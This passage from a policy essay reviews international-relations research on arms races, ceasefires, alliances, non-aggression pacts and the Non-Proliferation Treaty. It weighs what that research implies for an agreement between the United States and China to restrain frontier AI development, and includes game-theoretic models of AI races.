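A leader would also not necessarily lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. They learn from American models and published research, and copy methods that others have already paid to test. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. If American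 companies' compute were restricted, they would probably lose part of their lead but not all of it.

These are one analyst's estimates, and they would be wrong if Chinese companies could make the same discoveries themselves. They also add little to the case for an agreement, because if the United States could slow down without losing its lead, it wouldn't need China's signature to do so.

### Agreements between states that still expect cheating

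If Gray were right, rivals would reach agreements only after they had largely stopped being rivals. Vaynman argues that they often reach them while they still have good reason to distrust each other. Her evidence is a statistical analysis of the roughly 225 agreements she counts and archival studies of particular cases.

Vaynman's explanation begins with domestic politics. A new leader, a scandal or an election defeat can make outsiders less sure how a state will behave. A government is most uncertain when it sees a 50 percent chance that a rival has strong reasons to cheat, and fairly certain when it puts the chance at 10 or 90 percent. Vaynman argues that a move towards 50 percent from either direction can lead to an agreement.

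States that trust each other can do without a written agreement and the burden of monitoring it. If one of them becomes less predictable, the others may hedge by putting the limits in writing and adding light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Hostile states start without an agreement because each expects the other to cheat. When political change makes cheating less certain, they may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

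The same reasoning can produce both results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state and no restraint is worth 0. If the rival cheats, the state loses 6 without monitoring, 3 with light monitoring and nothing with intrusive monitoring, which catches every breach in time. Light monitoring costs 0.5 and intrusive monitoring costs 1.5.

| Chance that the rival cheats | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | Best choice |
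|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −2.0 | −0.7 | 0.1 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 90% | −5.0 | −2.8 | −1.1 | No restraint |

Friendly states hedge when the chance that the other side will cheat rises from 10 to 20 percent. Hostile states take a risk when it falls from 90 to 60 percent, even though their rival is still more likely to cheat than not. For hostile states, political change creates the opportunity for an agreement, but no agreement is worth signing without intrusive monitoring. Design therefore helps cause the agreement, although it can't explain the timing.

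The calculation also shows why comparing agreements can be misleading. Rivals choose intrusive monitoring when they trust each other least, so heavily monitored agreements might break down more often even if the monitoring helps. Statistical tests of design have to separate the effect of the monitoring from the effect of the distrust that led to it.

Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan met his advisers in a Miami hotel room to decide how much verification to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's difficulties, including the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made it possible. However, she acknowledges that there are few precise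 accounts of Soviet leaders' thinking.

Vaynman assumes that states can gain from mutual restraint and says her book does not take up the debate over whether arms control has benefits. A sceptic such as Mearsheimer could accept her findings and still say that domestic change altered what each government wanted. But if an agreement's terms made no difference, governments would have little reason to accept the risks of intrusive inspections.

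Vaynman's argument also suggests that a change of government could do more for an AI agreement than a steady relationship between two leaders. In November 2026 Trump's party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections, which could have made American policy harder to predict. But according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said the setbacks had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. If China's leaders agree, the elections created little of the uncertainty she has in mind.

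### When winning could destroy the winner

The sceptics' argument about AI also assumes that the winner of the race would benefit. But a state that lost control of its AI would suffer too, and in Gan's game this risk could make restraint worthwhile once advancing alone was dangerous enough. Other models differ on how dangerous it would have to be.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can move faster by taking less care. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Losing to a bitter enemy is also worth 0, so such a team considers a disaster no worse than the enemy winning. If there are two teams, ability counts as much as caution, and neither team knows its own ability or the other's, bitter enemies would each accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. If losing without a disaster were worth 0.5 instead, neither would take any risk.

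Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a catastrophe is worse than losing the race. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. Pausing is completely safe, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

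In this example, two equally capable states compete and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. In one version of the model, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If *C* is 2, the racing state's payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) = 0.45. The same formula gives the other payoffs.

| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
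| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |
| The state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, as in the prisoners' dilemma. When *C* is 2, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the difficulty is trust. When *C* is 10, it pauses whether or not its rival does.

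The general conditions depend on *s*, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and *L*, the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *B* measures the speed gained by racing and equals (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is the uncertainty about whether more capability or speed would bring victory. A state will pause if its rival pauses when

*C* ≥ *WL*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

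and will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *sWL*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

With *s* at 0.85, *L* at 0.5 and *σ* at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If the outcome is less certain, with *σ* at 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2. The result also depends on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried only a 5 percent risk, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

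The model reverses half of the sceptics' argument. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. That leader would pause whenever its rival did, however small the cost of catastrophe, *C*, because racing would hardly improve its chances of winning. The follower would pause only if *C* were at least 3.6. If *C* were between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause and the follower would race.

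But a "pause" in this model doesn't stop either side from getting superintelligence first. A leader that pauses while its rival races still has a 62 percent chance of doing so, and if both pause, its chance stays at 88 percent. The pause is closer to an agreement to take every precaution than to a lasting ban, so the model doesn't show that a leader would accept a freeze that let its rival catch up.

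It's also unclear whether governments fear AI enough. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argue that governments are growing more worried. Their evidence includes Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and a declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good".

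The model suggests that the terms of an agreement matter most when fear is moderate. Governments that are frightened enough will pause without a treaty. When they are less frightened, an agreement can help by giving each side evidence that the other has paused, or by reducing what the winner gains. If the two states agreed to share the benefits of superintelligence and this lowered *W* from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. A government that put *C* at 1 would then prefer to pause as long as its rival did. However, each state would have to believe that its rival would still share after gaining superintelligence.

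Evidence about a rival's progress could itself be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks when they knew more about each other's abilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, were less pessimistic. They concluded that states may cut corners when they discover they are nearly level but can be careful when they discover a wide gap, and that the second effect is usually larger. An inspection system that revealed each side's progress would therefore be riskier between close competitors, and ChinaTalk estimates that China is only six or seven months behind.

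## Do the terms of agreements change what states do?

Sceptics say that states mostly sign agreements they would have kept anyway. If so, a treaty could have a perfect record without having prevented anything. Suppose that, of ten pairs of rival states, six will stay at peace over the next decade and four will fight, whatever they sign. Each government can usually tell which group it is in, so only the six peaceful pairs sign a non-aggression treaty. Ten years later, none of the signatories have fought and all of the others have, even though the treaty prevented no wars.

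This is a selection effect, because states choose whether to sign and their reasons for signing also affect what happens afterwards. Selection can make a useless treaty look effective, but it can also hide the benefits of a useful one. Suppose instead that only the four dangerous pairs sign, because the peaceful ones see no need to, and that the treaty prevents two of the four wars. Half of the signatories then fight and none of the others do, so the treaty looks harmful although it has halved the number of wars. Intrusive monitoring could look ineffective for the same reason, judging by Vaynman's argument.

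Researchers usually deal with selection by comparing signatories with non-signatories that looked equally peaceful beforehand. This accounts only for differences they can measure, and governments know things about their own plans that are not in any dataset.

Researchers have disagreed about whether one International Monetary Fund obligation changes what governments do. Under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade, and each government decides when to accept the obligation. Simmons (2000) found that governments that accepted it generally complied. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, adjusted statistically for unobserved reasons for accepting and found that the obligation itself then had little effect. Simmons and Hopkins replied the same year by matching similar countries, and again found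 an effect. The results differed because each side made different assumptions about differences between countries that nobody could observe.

### Whether arms races lead to war

An agreement that stops an arms race prevents wars only if arms races help cause them. Arms races might instead prevent wars, since a state that arms in response to its rival may deter an attack.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each power's military spending and multiplied the two powers' growth rates just before the dispute. He took a high result as a sign that both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

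Critics found two serious problems with these figures. Multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, because 50 percent times 2 percent gives the same result as 10 percent times 10 percent. Wallace also counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate war, although the powers' decisions to fight were closely connected. By this method, a war of three powers against two would count as six wars.

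Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the index and the coding and examined major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. Only 25 percent of disputes after a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no arms race before them. He concluded that there was no apparent relationship between arms races and escalation to war. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes and found a positive link in every combination. Leaving out the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference.

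The table compares Wallace's result with one of Diehl's counts and one of Sample's, which used Diehl's measure on a larger set of disputes.

| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Diehl's data, disputes were about twice as likely to become wars if they followed an arms race, but only 13 disputes did, and three of those became wars. If arms races made no difference, at least three of the 12 wars in his data would still fall among those 13 disputes about a quarter of the time by chance. He had too few cases to establish a link or rule one out.

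Sample's larger count allows a firmer test. Wars made up 31 of the 257 disputes, so if arms races were irrelevant, about 6.4 of the 53 disputes that followed one should have become wars (53 × 31/257). The actual number was 14. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the actual numbers are from the expected ones, gives a value of 13. Chance would produce a value at least that large only about three times in 10,000 if the disputes were independent of one another, but they often weren't.

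All three studies covered only disputes, which creates a selection effect of its own. If an arms race deters a rival from starting a dispute, that success never enters the data. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. Ten of the racing pairs have a dispute, and four of those disputes become wars. Forty of the other pairs have a dispute, and eight of those become wars. A researcher who studied only disputes would conclude that racing doubled the chance of war, from 20 to 40 percent, even though the racing pairs fought half as many wars as the others.

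Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, studied pairs of states between 1816 and 1993 whose leaders regarded each other as rivals. They identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Pairs in an arms race were more likely than other rival pairs to have disputes and to go to war, which is evidence against the idea that arms races deter conflict.

Hostility might still cause both the arms race and the war, in which case stopping the race would do little to prevent war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests of whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals and by modelling disputes and wars as separate processes. But some rivals are much more hostile than others, and a rivalry can last for a century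 while its intensity rises and falls.

Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou describe the debate as close to stalemate because spending figures don't reveal motives. Two states may arm at the same time by coincidence, or because each fears someone else. Their own study of Greece and the Ottoman Empire includes a clearer case, in which the race itself created a motive for war. After losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnought battleships. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later. Because Greece expected to be weaker in the meantime, its prime minister and the head of its general staff began to explore a preventive war. The reason to attack disappeared when the First World War broke out and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

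Sample's later work, which Nioutsikos and colleagues review, found that arms races between major powers were linked to war only before 1945. Nuclear weapons may have made leaders more cautious, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that other explanations are hard to rule out.

Even before 1945, ending arms races would not have prevented most wars. In Sample's count, 14 of the 31 wars grew out of disputes that followed an arms race. If those disputes had become wars only as often as the others did, there would have been about four such wars, or about ten fewer. This assumes that the races caused the whole difference. The number of wars prevented could be higher if races also started disputes, or lower if hostility caused both the races and the wars.

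### Ceasefires with and without safeguards

The best evidence that particular terms matter comes from ceasefires, which can last for days or decades. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, studied 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 to find out whether stronger terms helped peace last or, as sceptics would expect, merely appeared where peace was likely to last anyway.

Her method, hazard analysis, estimates the risk that war will resume at each point, given that peace has lasted until then. Small changes in this risk add up. If the risk is 10 percent a year, peace has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a safeguard cuts the risk to 5 percent, the chance rises to 60 percent. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

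Stronger agreements still went with longer peace after Fortna controlled for other conditions that affect the prospects for peace, including how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was. In *Scraps of Paper?* she singled out four kinds of term: demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by a third party, peacekeeping, and joint commissions to resolve disputes. She did not include limits on weapons. The four kinds of term make a surprise attack harder, make it more damaging to the attacker or stop an accident from turning into a war.

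The details of a term also matter. A demilitarized zone has separated the two Koreas since 1953. Israel and Syria agreed to demilitarized zones in 1949 without settling who had authority over the land. Those zones kept armies back but created a new dispute over who could farm there, and the two countries fought over it until 1967.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argued instead that ceasefires fail when states think they could now get a better deal by returning to war. This is more likely if outsiders stopped the fighting before both sides had learned what to expect from continuing. The truce that the United Nations arranged in Palestine in June 1948 lasted only four weeks.

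One study found that ceasefires brought about by outside pressure were considerably more likely to fail. After accounting for this pressure and for how consistent the battlefield results had been, it found little evidence that stronger agreements made peace last longer.

Werner and Yuen's result weakens Fortna's but doesn't overturn it. With only 48 ceasefires in the data, adding two or three explanatory variables can change which variables seem to matter, especially if mediators who press for a ceasefire also press for monitoring and buffer zones. Safeguards may also look less effective than they are if governments save the strongest ones for the ceasefires most likely to fail.

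Research on civil wars hasn't settled the question either. *Why Peace endures* (Caplan, 2017) found no consensus among scholars on what makes peace last. One study it reviewed, by Hartzell, Hoddie and Rothchild, found that settlements held best when the war had been long, the previous government had been democratic, threatened groups received their own territory to govern, and outsiders guaranteed everyone's security. Only the last two are terms that negotiators can write into an agreement.

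Evidence from both kinds of war therefore supports third-party guarantees. But they are the hardest to copy in an agreement between the United States and China, because no outside state is strong enough to protect either from the other.

### Promises to help an ally

Alliances offer a much larger set of written promises, and the outbreak of war clearly tested many of them. Early studies estimated that states kept these promises only about a quarter of the time. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) suspected that earlier researchers had counted promises that states never made.

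Leeds and colleagues read what each treaty required. Many alliances applied only to a particular enemy or region, or only if the ally was attacked. In August 1914, for example, Italy stayed out of the war on the grounds that its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary was defensive. When the researchers counted only the wars that triggered a treaty's terms, they found that states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

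*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used updated data and extended the period to 2003. It estimated that states fulfilled about 50 percent of their alliance commitments in war overall, with 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. The rate also varied with the kind of promise.

| Promise | How often states kept it in war, 1816–2003 |
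|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 78% |
| To join an attack | 74% |
| To defend the ally | 41% |
| Not to attack the ally | 37% |

Most defence pacts may have been reliable despite these figures, because attackers usually avoid targets whose allies seem likely to fight. Wars therefore tend to involve the weakest alliances. Suppose that allies would honour 80 of 100 defence pacts, and that attackers challenge eight of those by mistake and 12 of the other 20. Allies then keep their promises in only eight of the 20 wars, or 40 percent, although they would have honoured 80 percent of all the pacts. The fall after 1945 could partly reflect the same process, because the strongest alliances, such as NATO, faced few direct attacks.

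Conversely, a high rate wouldn't prove that the treaties changed anyone's behaviour. States usually ally with countries they already want to protect, and they can word a promise to cover only the wars they would join anyway. Leeds and colleagues matched wording to behaviour, which shows that governments choose their words carefully but doesn't show that the words bound them.

### Whether promises deter or encourage attack

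A better test of an alliance is whether disputes begin at all. *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (Leeds 2003) examined pairs of states from 1816 to 1944, treating each state in turn as a possible attacker, and looked at what other states had promised to each of them.

A state was less likely to start a dispute if an outsider had promised to defend the potential target, and more likely if an outsider had promised to join the attacker or merely stay neutral. The neutrality result matters for arms control because a promise that sounds peaceful can make war easier by removing an attacker's fear of a second enemy.

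The best-known example is the pact that Germany and the Soviet Union signed in August 1939, which may have encouraged Hitler to attack Poland. It assured him that the Soviet Union would not oppose him, and he invaded nine days later. Britain's promise to defend Poland did not stop him.

Later studies disagree about defence pacts. Johnson and Leeds (2011) extended the analysis beyond 1944 and again found that the pacts discouraged attacks. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter?*, compared states' relations before and after they formed an alliance and found little evidence of deterrence in the years before nuclear weapons. Leeds and Johnson defended their result in 2017. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since states often look for allies when they already expect conflict. If disputes rise after an alliance forms, the alliance may have provoked a rival, or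 its members may have foreseen a threat.

In all of these studies, deterrence depends on outsiders who might fight. An AI agreement between only two rivals would lack that deterrent, although other states could still affect the agreement. For instance, chip-producing countries that promised to keep supplying one rival whatever it did might make it more willing to break the limits.

### Promises between the rivals themselves

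Non-aggression pacts are closer to an AI agreement because each party promises to restrain itself. *Contracting for Peace* (Mattes and Vonnahme, 2010) compared pairs of states with and without such pacts, accounting for other influences on conflict, and found that those with a pact were less likely to come into conflict with each other.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept their non-aggression promises only 37 percent of the time, but they counted only promises that were tested by a war. Mattes and Vonnahme also counted the years in which nothing happened, so their results reflect pacts that prevented a war. The two findings can therefore both be true.

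The main reason to doubt the favourable result is that states may sign pacts because their relations have already improved. Two governments that have just settled a border dispute may sign one to celebrate, for example, and statistical controls may not fully capture the improvement. The German and Soviet governments, by contrast, distrusted each other deeply and signed their pact because it suited both for the moment. Germany attacked the Soviet Union 22 months later, after Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings. A state that relies on a pact can be worse off than with no pact if the other side breaks it. Most of these findings concern bilateral promises, and pacts among many states may work differently.

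### The promise not to build nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only agreement in these studies that limits a technology. Most countries that joined it have never tried to build a nuclear weapon, but most of them probably never wanted one. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to separate the treaty's effect from this selection effect.

Governments differ in how willing they are to join treaties in general. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated this willingness from the treaties each government had joined other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then compared countries with similar estimates. Those that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than those that hadn't.

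The estimate is an ingenious but imperfect substitute for something researchers can't observe. A government might join every treaty on trade, pollution and human rights and still want a bomb because of one dangerous neighbour. Another might avoid treaties on principle and have no interest in nuclear weapons. If the decision to join depended mainly on particular reasons like these, accounting for a general willingness to sign would not remove the selection effect.

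The result also applies to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a whole. Members accept inspections, gain easier access to civilian nuclear technology and face pressure from powerful states if they cheat. The statistics can't show which of these kept members from building weapons, or whether membership would have worked without the pressure. North Korea built a bomb after joining, and India, Israel and Pakistan built theirs without joining. Four countries are too few to show which missing term would have made a difference.

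### How far the results apply to limits on AI

The studies measure several different outcomes, and none measures whether an agreement stopped two leading powers from racing.

| Feature | Outcome measured | Direction of the finding | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer zones, guarantees, peacekeeping and joint commissions | How long peace lasts after a ceasefire | Longer (Fortna) | Moderate; Werner and Yuen found little effect |
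| Ceasefire under outside pressure | How long peace lasts | Shorter (Werner and Yuen) | Moderate; few cases |
| Precise conditions for helping an ally | Whether states keep the promise in war | Kept 74.5% of the time to 1944, about 50% to 2003 | A rate, not an effect of the wording |
| Promise to defend a possible target | Whether a dispute begins | Less often (Leeds) | Moderate; disputed before 1945 |
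| Promise to help an attacker or stay neutral | Whether a dispute begins | More often (Leeds) | Moderate; covers 1816–1944 |
| Bilateral non-aggression promise | Conflict between the parties | Less (Mattes and Vonnahme) | Moderate; selection remains likely |
| Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Pursuit of nuclear weapons | Less (Fuhrmann and Lupu) | Fairly strong for the whole treaty, unknown for each term |

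These results count against the strongest sceptical claim, that terms make no difference. If that were true, defensive and neutrality promises should not be associated with opposite results, and the link between safeguards and longer peace should have disappeared when Fortna controlled for the conditions in which each war ended. But the evidence gives little support to the idea that good drafting can keep parties in an agreement they want to leave.

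The Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles an AI limit more in its subject than in the states it restrains. It bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 kept theirs and promised only to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty is therefore a fairly close precedent for an AI agreement that stops smaller states from building frontier systems. It is a weaker precedent for one that stops the United States and China, because the two leading countries would have to give up something they already have or expect to have soon.

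The ceasefire results suggest particular terms for an AI agreement, though physical terms such as demilitarized zones would need an equivalent. A demilitarized zone works because an army has to cross it before attacking, which takes time and is easy to see. An AI agreement might do something similar by setting limits well below the level the parties consider dangerous, so that a state that broke them would still have to advance further to reach that level. This would help only if progress were gradual and the other side could observe it.

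The link between arms races and war is a weaker guide to AI. Researchers have measured arms races mainly by military spending, whereas rivals in AI also compete over the quality of their systems. Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races in numbers were more likely to end in war than races in quality. If he was right, and if the link between arms races and war has been absent among major powers since 1945, limiting an AI race might prevent fewer wars than the older figures suggest. Preventing accidents would then be a larger part of the case for an agreement.

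Joint commissions are probably the easiest ceasefire term to transfer to AI agreements, because they need neither a buffer zone nor an outside guarantor. They would have many disputes to resolve over what counts as a dangerous training run. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could become such a commission if the two governments added a procedure for deciding who is right.

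## Which states have to belong?

A joint American-Chinese commission would have to satisfy only two governments. This is the main attraction of a small agreement, because each extra member brings its own demands to the negotiations and gives the others one more government to watch. But a limit that binds only two states leaves the rest free to catch up, host data centres for companies that want to escape the rules, or form a rival bloc.

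Fordham and Poast (2016) pointed out in *All Alliances Are Multilateral* that any alliance could have had three or more members, so a pact between two states also reflects a decision to leave others out. Negotiators of an AI agreement would likewise have to decide whether to include each state that might one day matter.

### When another member helps

If every member monitors every other, an agreement with *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of states monitoring each other. Two states form one pair, five form ten, and the 193 members of the United Nations would form 18,528. A shared inspectorate would need only one relationship with each member, though every member would have to trust the inspectors. Some pairs also matter more than others. In a five-member agreement, the United States would worry far more about China than about Britain.

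The benefit of admitting a state depends on how easily it could undo the limit from outside. Let *p* be the chance that it does so as an outsider, *q* the chance that it does so as a member, and *b* the chance that its demands wreck the negotiations. Inviting it makes a lasting limit more likely if

(1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that joining the agreement cuts a state's chance of undoing the limit from 10 to 2 percent. Inviting that state is then worthwhile if it has less than about an 8 percent chance of wrecking the talks. If two founders keep to the limit and five such states stay outside, acting independently, the limit has a 59 percent chance of surviving. Inviting all five would raise this to 70 percent if each had a 5 percent chance of wrecking the talks, but lower it to 40 percent if each had a 15 percent chance.

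Most states have no realistic prospect of training a frontier model soon, so leaving them out at first would do little harm. The founders can also reduce *b* by settling the terms among themselves and inviting others afterwards, when a refusal can no longer block the agreement. However, latecomers have to accept rules written for somebody else's benefit, and they may want compensation.

### Rivals in the same alliance

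Governments have sometimes allied with a rival to restrain it. *Alliances, 1815–1945* (Schroeder, 1976) argues that states used alliances to manage their partners as well as to fight their enemies. *Dangerous Alliances* (Weitsman, 2004) calls an alliance between mutually hostile states "tethering", and one of its examples is the Three Emperors' League of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia.

Austria-Hungary and Russia competed for influence in the Balkans. Their emperors and Germany's agreed in 1873 to consult one another, but the arrangement broke down in the Balkan crisis later that decade. In 1881 the three powers signed a secret treaty with firmer terms. Each promised to stay neutral if another went to war with a fourth power, and none would accept changes to Ottoman territory in Europe without the agreement of all three. They renewed it in 1884 and let it lapse in 1887, after Austria-Hungary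 and Russia had quarrelled over Bulgaria.

The two rivals did not fight each other while the treaty lasted, which is consistent with the treaty having restrained them. But they also stayed at peace for 27 years after it lapsed, so it is uncertain how much the treaty contributed.

The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to keep France without allies, and the League helped by binding the most likely candidates to Germany. Germany replaced the League with a separate treaty with Russia but declined to renew it in 1890. Russia no longer felt bound to Germany, and France, which the League had excluded, was the obvious partner. The two were allies by 1894. An AI agreement that left out a state with advanced chips or many skilled engineers would run the same risk.

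### Two blocs in 1914

By 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary, with Italy loosely attached, faced France and Russia, with Britain loosely attached. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain had all joined the war.

Scholars disagree about how far the blocs caused this. Christensen and Snyder (1990) argued in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that governments that believed attackers had the advantage tied themselves so closely to their allies that one reckless member could drag the rest into war. The historian Fritz Fischer thought German leaders had wanted a war, or at least accepted the risk of one, for Germany's own gain. If he was right, Austria-Hungary didn't drag Germany into the war.

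The wording of the treaties explains little about why the war spread in 1914. Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary required it to help against a Russian attack, but did not require it to support an Austrian attack on Serbia. Russia had no treaty obligation to defend Serbia, and Britain had none to fight for France. The blocs had more effect through the war plans that generals had based on them. German planners expected France to fight beside Russia, so they intended to defeat France first by marching through Belgium. The invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

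The wider record is consistent with this but does not establish the cause. Peace Science Digest's *Are Alliances a Prerequisite for Multiparty War?* summarises a study by Vasquez and Rundlett, who found that 95 percent of the participants in the First World War had earlier alliances. The War Prevention Initiative reports that, across all the wars in the study, alliances preceded 91 percent of the 35 wars with several participants and 58 percent of the 55 wars between two states.

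Those percentages imply that about half of the 64 wars with earlier alliances involved more than two states, compared with three of the 26 without them. Part of this large difference is probably a selection effect, since states tend to ally with those they already expect to fight beside.

Trade between the blocs might make them less dangerous. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) presents a model in which no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable without trade. Trade encourages states to form more alliances, which makes them harder to attack, and it gives them less reason to attack an ally. Jackson and Nei note that wars between states became much rarer after 1950 as trade grew, although nuclear weapons are another possible reason. If they are right, splitting AI into American and Chinese supply chains would remove one thing that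 could keep the two blocs at peace.

### What a pact tells outsiders

States that stay outside an agreement still have to decide how to respond to it. Lupu and Poast (2016), in *Team of former rivals*, argued that governments sign non-aggression pacts largely for the benefit of outsiders. Leaders who have just ended a rivalry know that war between them has become less likely, but investors and other governments may not, so the leaders use a pact to tell them publicly.

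Researchers had usually split pacts into pairs of states, which turns one agreement among five states into ten separate cases. Lupu and Poast treated each group as a single case and calculated the share of its pairs whose rivalry had ended in the previous ten years. A group of three states with one such pair would score one-third.

Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* reports that researchers compared 137 pacts formed between 1900 and 2001 with a random sample of 10,531 groups of states that formed none. On a measure of recently ended rivalries within each group, the groups with pacts averaged 0.037 and the others 0.007. After allowing for common threats, distance, power and other influences, the researchers estimated that a group in which every pair had recently ended a rivalry was about five times as likely to form a pact as a group in which no pair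 had.

But both averages are very low. A two-member pact can score only 0 or 1, and the scores of 137 pacts with an average of 0.037 total about 5. So at most five two-member pacts can have followed a recently ended rivalry. The theory may be right about those cases and still not explain most pacts. The sample is also loosely defined, since only 29 of the 137 agreements have "non-aggression" in their titles and many are friendship treaties.

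The study explains why pacts form, but it does not test whether pacts among several states keep the peace better than pacts between two. Only 14 of the 137 pacts had more than two members. The study also does not settle whether other states believe what the members tell them. *Aid for Non-aggression* (Williams, 2025) examined pacts between rich donor countries and the recipients of their aid. Other countries traded more with the members only if the donor had also given substantial aid. A joint American and Chinese promise to restrain AI might likewise persuade few other governments unless the two countries each gave up something visible, such as a large data centre under construction.

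### How the nuclear powers bought restraint

Scholars give two explanations for why almost every state accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms. One is that the treaty was a "grand bargain", in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the option of acquiring them because they thought the treaty's benefits were worth it. The other is that the treaty was a cartel that the superpowers imposed on the rest.

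*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes a regime that relied on both willing membership and coercion. Most states joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, provided that their neighbours also held back. A few wanted nuclear weapons anyway, and the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce them. The superpowers could sustain this only because so few states needed coercing. Working together also stopped either superpower from exploiting the other's efforts, for example by befriending a state that the other had just punished.

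According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have promoted a nuclear nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each saw advantages in letting selected clients acquire nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China had built bombs and become much more difficult allies.

In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubted this explanation. He thought that Moscow mainly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other. He cited a Soviet diplomat who said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one could lead to a third world war. When India tested a device in 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. The United States was also lenient when it needed an ally, and temporarily set aside its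 objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Collusion therefore worked best against states that neither superpower needed. An AI agreement could have the same weakness, since the United States might overlook a breach by Israel or Japan, and China might overlook one by Russia.

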